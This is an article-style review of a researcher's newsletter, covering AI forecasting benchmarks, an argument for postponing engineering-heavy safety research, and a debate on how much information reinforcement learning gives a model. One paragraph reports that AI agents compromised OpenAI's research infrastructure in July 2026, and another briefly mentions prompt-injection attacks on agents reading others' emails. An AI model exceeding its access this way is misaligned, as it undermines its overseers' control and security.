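Paleka returned to the subject in two newsletter posts from about November 2025, whose openings appear in Reletter. In "What's the deal with RL and forecasting?", Paleka describes forecasting as "very tempting as a machine learning task". Forecasting requires understanding the present world and reasoning causally about how it will change. The second post, "Even superhuman AI forecasters are only as good as your questions", begins with the prospect that AI might soon become much better at forecasting, "at least for precise forecasting questions". Paleka then asks what people should do in that case, and whether such a system would be artificial general intelligence.

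*We should be scaling RL on forecasting* makes the optimistic case that a strongly superhuman forecaster would immediately let organizations make superhuman decisions, by forecasting the outcome of each option. But someone would still have to think of the options and decide which outcomes matter, a difficulty that the title of the second post points to. For example, a government could get an excellent forecast of next year's inflation and still miss a banking crisis because nobody asked for a forecast about the banks.

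### AI forecasters in 2026

When Paleka and colleagues published their warnings, the best human forecasters were still clearly ahead of AI systems. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) were still ahead in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. The gap has since almost disappeared. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

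Metaculus runs a separate tournament between AI systems and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be chance. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Still, four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot.

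The forecasters answered before anyone knew the outcomes, so the warnings about leaks don't undermine these results. Leaks are still a danger for developers who train or tune their systems on past questions. Gambling is also possible, especially on leaderboards with hundreds of entries, though the Metaculus comparison is less vulnerable because it pools ten bots.

A bigger concern is that entrants can copy the current market price, which ForecastBench gives them for questions that come from prediction markets. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that none had beaten that price once he allowed for the number of tests. A high score on those questions is therefore weak evidence of independent skill. The superforecasters hadn't beaten the price either, so the result doesn't show that the AI systems are bad.

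The mix of questions also matters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objected that claims that AI had matched superforecasters relied on questions about data series, where AI has the largest advantage. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but they did lead on market questions in April, by 80.3 to 75.8. By July, Cassi's system had passed them on those questions too. A second objection, in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, has held up better. The superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

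The largest open question, which is close to the one in Paleka's newsletter, is how quickly AI's forecasting success fades on non-traditional questions. Alexander (2026) raises it in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, where he accepts that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions. One of his examples is the conditional question of how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

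Consistency checks could help here because they don't require a known outcome. A tester can ask for the chance of a Democratic win, the chance of a crash given a win, and the chance of both, then see whether the first two multiply to give the third. This rule tracked accuracy best in 2024. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%, which suggests that the simplest checks may no longer catch much. Repeating the 2024 measurements on current systems would show whether the harder checks still do.

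## The newsletter and the case for postponing some research

Paleka started the newsletter in 2022 under the name *AI Safety Takes*. It apparently grew out of monthly Twitter threads that collected new safety research. Paleka described an early issue, *February 2023 safety news*, as a "better version of the monthly Twitter thread".

That issue was a digest that covered "unspeakable" tokens, which language models fail to repeat; the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney; and a way to use human feedback during pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. It also covered a paper on prompt injection. Paleka commented that these attacks are really dangerous when the user doesn't control everything the model reads, as when an agent opens emails from other people.

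By 2025 Paleka was mostly writing essays. The five latest posts that Reletter listed in June 2026 all date from about November 2025. Two are on forecasting, one is a reply to an article about reinforcement learning, and one is on the benefits of writing in public. The fifth is a list of things for AI researchers to be thankful for. The first item is that a company still offered access to a very large "base" model, which hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. Paleka thought this made "zero economic sense", since only a few researchers and enthusiasts have any use for one.

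No new issue had appeared by June 2026, about seven months after the last one. Reletter still described the newsletter as active and monthly, though its 35 issues between 2022 and November 2025 averaged about one every five weeks.

In "Writing in public is still underrated", the latest of the 35 posts, Paleka wrote of the earlier ones that "my life and work are genuinely better for it". Paleka had recently met several people, some of them readers of the newsletter, who had very interesting ideas but never wrote them down. This is one person's experience, and people who got nothing out of a newsletter are less likely to write about it. But the advice to write in public fits Paleka's best-developed argument about research, that people should often write down an idea now and build it later.

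### The argument for waiting

Paleka argued for postponing some research in *You should delay engineering heavy research*, around the start of 2025. The argument began as a New Year's resolution not to work on any bigger project without a clear reason for doing it now.

AI tools had been saving Paleka more coding time every year since 2021. By the end of 2024, AI agents could do some coding tasks that took machine learning researchers up to two hours. As far as Paleka could tell, AI was improving more slowly at softer skills, such as coming up with ideas. He therefore argued that researchers should postpone a project if it is mostly coding and its value doesn't depend on when it is finished. Paleka thought that many projects were "better off as Google Docs until your AI agent intern can implement them".

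Paleka compared this to a puzzle about space travel. Suppose a probe leaves in 2025 for Alpha Centauri, about 4.4 light-years away, at 5% of the speed of light. It arrives in 2113. If engineers can double the speed by 2040, a probe that leaves then arrives in 2084, so the early launch was a waste. Paleka's example from AI was that a training run of several years, started in 2022, would not have produced a better language model than a much shorter run started in 2024.

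Paleka acknowledged that a research project, unlike a space probe in flight, can be upgraded along the way, since a researcher can switch to better tools and have a language model rewrite the old code. Starting too early is therefore a smaller mistake in research than in space travel. Paleka still thought it was a mistake, because safety researchers tend to have far more half-formed ideas than time to try them, and can use any time saved on one project for another.

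The suggested rule is to assume that coding time falls at some plausible rate, such as 50% a year. At that rate, a project that needs 400 hours of coding now would need 200 hours next year and 100 the year after. Before starting any significant technical work, the researcher writes down what it is for and why it has to happen this year rather than in two years.

Waiting saves less time when part of a project is work that AI doesn't speed up. If the same project also takes 200 hours of thinking and writing, the total falls from 600 hours to 300, so waiting two years saves half the work instead of three quarters.

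Paleka deliberately set aside the question of when AI will match people at everything. The argument requires only that coding keeps getting cheaper.

### Work that should not wait

Paleka listed several kinds of work that can be worth doing as soon as possible:

- security research that loses value with delay, such as finding a vulnerability before attackers exploit it
- research that removes an obstacle to work that people were going to do anyway
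- projects that teach the researcher important skills that AI won't soon make obsolete
- studies of current AI systems that can influence technical or policy debates already under way
- demonstrations of a new research agenda, meant to get many other researchers to think about it

Influencing a debate or launching an agenda takes time, because ideas have to spread from person to person. Paleka therefore warned that such work may not be worth doing for people with neither an established reputation nor a concrete plan for reaching the right audience. Technical research has a similar problem, since insights from outside the leading AI companies might never make it into those companies' models.

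These exceptions are broad enough that most safety researchers could argue that their current project helps a colleague or informs some debate. Most of the rule's benefit probably comes from making them write that argument down, so they can see whether it is sound.

### Five papers from 2024

Paleka then went through five papers from the previous year and asked whether each one should have come later.

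| Paper | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing part of a commercial model | Right time | Researchers should normally publish a vulnerability right away |
| Survey of open problems in language model safety | Right time | Other researchers use it as a reference |
| Capture-the-flag competition | Too early | The results depend on models that are now out of date, and the same paper would take less work in 2026 |
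| Refusal and a single direction | Right time | Later research built on it |
| Consistency checks for forecasters | Too early | Good AI forecasters didn't exist yet, and the tools of 2025 would have cut the engineering drastically |

Paleka concluded that "half of them were mistimed", a slight overstatement, since he judged two of the five papers mistimed. Conferences had accepted all five at the first attempt or were likely to, and some already had many citations, so even the mistimed papers were successes by the usual standards of the field.

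Paleka estimated that even the extraction paper's mathematics would take only days in a 2025 follow-up if OpenAI's o3 model was as good as promised. Paleka also thought a quick 15-page version of the forecasting paper might have been more efficient than the 56 pages the team wrote.

The verdict on the forecasting paper has held up fairly well. AI systems caught up with superforecasters only in 2026, so the checks could have been run on better systems by then. Still, anyone who repeats the measurements can compare their results with those from 2024.

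Paleka's audit did not cover whether someone else would have done the work anyway. Several teams had worked on ideas similar to those in the refusal paper, before and after it came out. This competition makes any one paper less necessary, but it also makes waiting riskier for a researcher who wants to be first.

### Objections to waiting

One reader asked whether this was really an argument for speeding up AI. The reader reasoned that until the right moment to launch a spaceship, the useful work is building better engines, which in AI means more capable models.

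Many safety researchers fear that AI will become dangerous before anyone knows how to control it, and speeding it up would leave them less time. The argument for postponing research therefore supports speeding up AI only if the sole goal is to finish research with less effort. The spaceship comparison leaves out this risk, since a faster ship does no harm by arriving early. Coding tools are also improving without safety researchers' help, so someone who wants AI to progress more slowly can still follow Paleka's advice.

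The reader had a point, though, because OpenAI now uses similar reasoning. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it wanted to automate AI research partly in the hope that automated researchers could help solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It also wrote that it could not assume progress on safety would keep up with progress on capabilities.

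Waiting too long is the more serious danger. Another reader took the essay as advice to prepare for a final sprint on safety just before AI becomes too powerful to control, and worried that people would miss the moment without realizing it.

Suppose a result is worth 1,000 hours of a researcher's time, and the coding takes 400 hours now or 100 hours in two years. Waiting saves 300 hours. But if there is a 30% chance that the result will come too late to be useful, the expected loss is also 300 hours, and waiting gains nothing. For a result worth 3,000 hours, a 10% chance cancels the saving. Paleka's rule therefore suits minor projects better than important ones, unless the researcher is confident that the important ones will still be useful later.

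It can be hard to know which research can safely wait. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, restored it with much tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. A researcher who decided in early 2025 to postpone research on monitoring and containing agents by two years would not yet have started when this happened. Paleka's exception for security research would probably have covered such work, but only if the researcher had foreseen the problem.

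Paleka's own reservation was that research also produces better researchers, and that it is hard to gain experience without hands-on work. This matters most for doctoral students, who write their first papers partly to learn how. AI may make the coding skills they learn less valuable, but building experiments also teaches them which results to trust and which ideas are feasible. Someone who had put off all engineering since 2025 might now have excellent agents but a poor sense of what to ask them to do. I consider this a stronger reason against waiting than Paleka did, at least for beginners.

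### How the forecast has held up

Nearly two years later, OpenAI's figures allow a partial test. In September 2026, the company announced that it had what it called an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, OpenAI's agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organization. By mid-August they were working 3.1 days for every day of human work.

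A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), this one subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed in November. It estimated that in October agents working without help finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Assuming people did all the other tasks by hand, the share left to them fell by about 30% in seven months, from 77% to 54%. At that pace it would fall by about 46% in a year, close to the 50% that Paleka suggested. The match is partly luck. The calculation leaves out time spent checking the agents' work and the help agents give on tasks they can't finish alone. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so those tasks may not be typical of their work.

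The averages combine very different results. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A single rate for all coding, like the one in Paleka's rule, is therefore too crude for decisions about a particular project.

Paleka's rule also considers only hours, not money. According to OpenAI's September report, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices by mid-August. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the figure for the heaviest users at up to $23,000. Few university labs could pay that much, so a doctoral student who waited two years may not have saved as many hours as the rule assumes.

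There is much less evidence on choosing ideas. In the September report, very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning, and people still set OpenAI's research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. This fits Paleka's view that AI was improving faster at coding than at ideas.

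But a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out, so planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it. The figures also don't separate what agents can't do from what researchers prefer to do themselves. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI becomes as good at choosing projects as at coding them, a folder of ideas will lose much of its value, and the case for thinking now and building later will be weaker.

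### The exchange with Dwarkesh Patel

How fast AI improves at different kinds of work depends partly on how companies train it. In late 2025 Paleka discussed this in a reply to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information.

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token and then sees the right one. In reinforcement learning, it may write tens of thousands of tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded. Patel compared the two in bits, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If the model has a probability p of giving the right answer, seeing that answer provides

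−log₂ p bits,

while a right-or-wrong signal provides, on average,

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At a success rate of 50%, both formulas give one bit. At 1%, the model gets about 6.6 bits from the correct answer but only 0.08 from the right-or-wrong signal, because the signal is almost always "wrong". Patel added that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing. A model that starts from one success in 100,000 would therefore get almost no information from the signal for most of its training.

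The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* makes a similar case and treats this difference in information as a key distinction between the two methods.

Paleka had been trying to understand reinforcement learning and read Patel's article with interest, but replied that "the main technical point in the post is wrong".

Other readers found problems too. At a success rate of 90%, Patel's formulas give 0.15 bits for seeing the answer and 0.47 bits for being told only whether a guess was right. The comparison can't be fair, because anyone who sees the right answer also learns whether their guess was right. The first formula measures the surprise of one particular answer, while the second averages over both possible results.

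A fairer comparison averages the information gained in each case. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, seeing the right one provides about 1.49 bits on average, while learning only whether a guess was right provides 0.91. With this correction, reinforcement learning never provides more information than seeing the right answer.

Some readers doubted that computing needs follow tenfold improvements in the success rate, and suggested tenfold reductions in the error rate as a better guide. Going from 90% to 99% success would then take as much computing as reaching 90%. This would help the case for the right-or-wrong signal, because much more of the training would happen at high success rates, where that signal is at less of a disadvantage.

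By July 2026 reinforcement learning was working well enough that its success was puzzling, given how little information it provides to the model. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that a model can improve strongly in as few as ten training steps. The proposed explanation, which its author calls speculative, is that most of the information in pretraining, such as the exact choice of a word in the middle of a solution, has little to do with any given task. The reward carries far less information, but all of it is about whether the model succeeded.

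One piece of evidence for this is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, token by token, supplies far more information than reinforcement learning but works less well. Patel had already acknowledged that the bits from reinforcement learning were especially valuable. The 2026 post accepts his point that a model must succeed some of the time before reinforcement learning can do much, which is why companies first train models on examples that resemble the task.

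This may be part of the reason AI has improved so quickly at coding. A program often passes or fails its tests within minutes, and current models pass often enough to learn from the result. Patel worried that such rewards would not teach models to step back and use good judgment, even on longer tasks. Choosing a research project requires that kind of judgment, and it takes much longer to learn whether the choice was good. Paleka judged the timing of the 2024 papers only after the year was over, and whether the forecasting paper was well timed depended on how good AI forecasters would later become.
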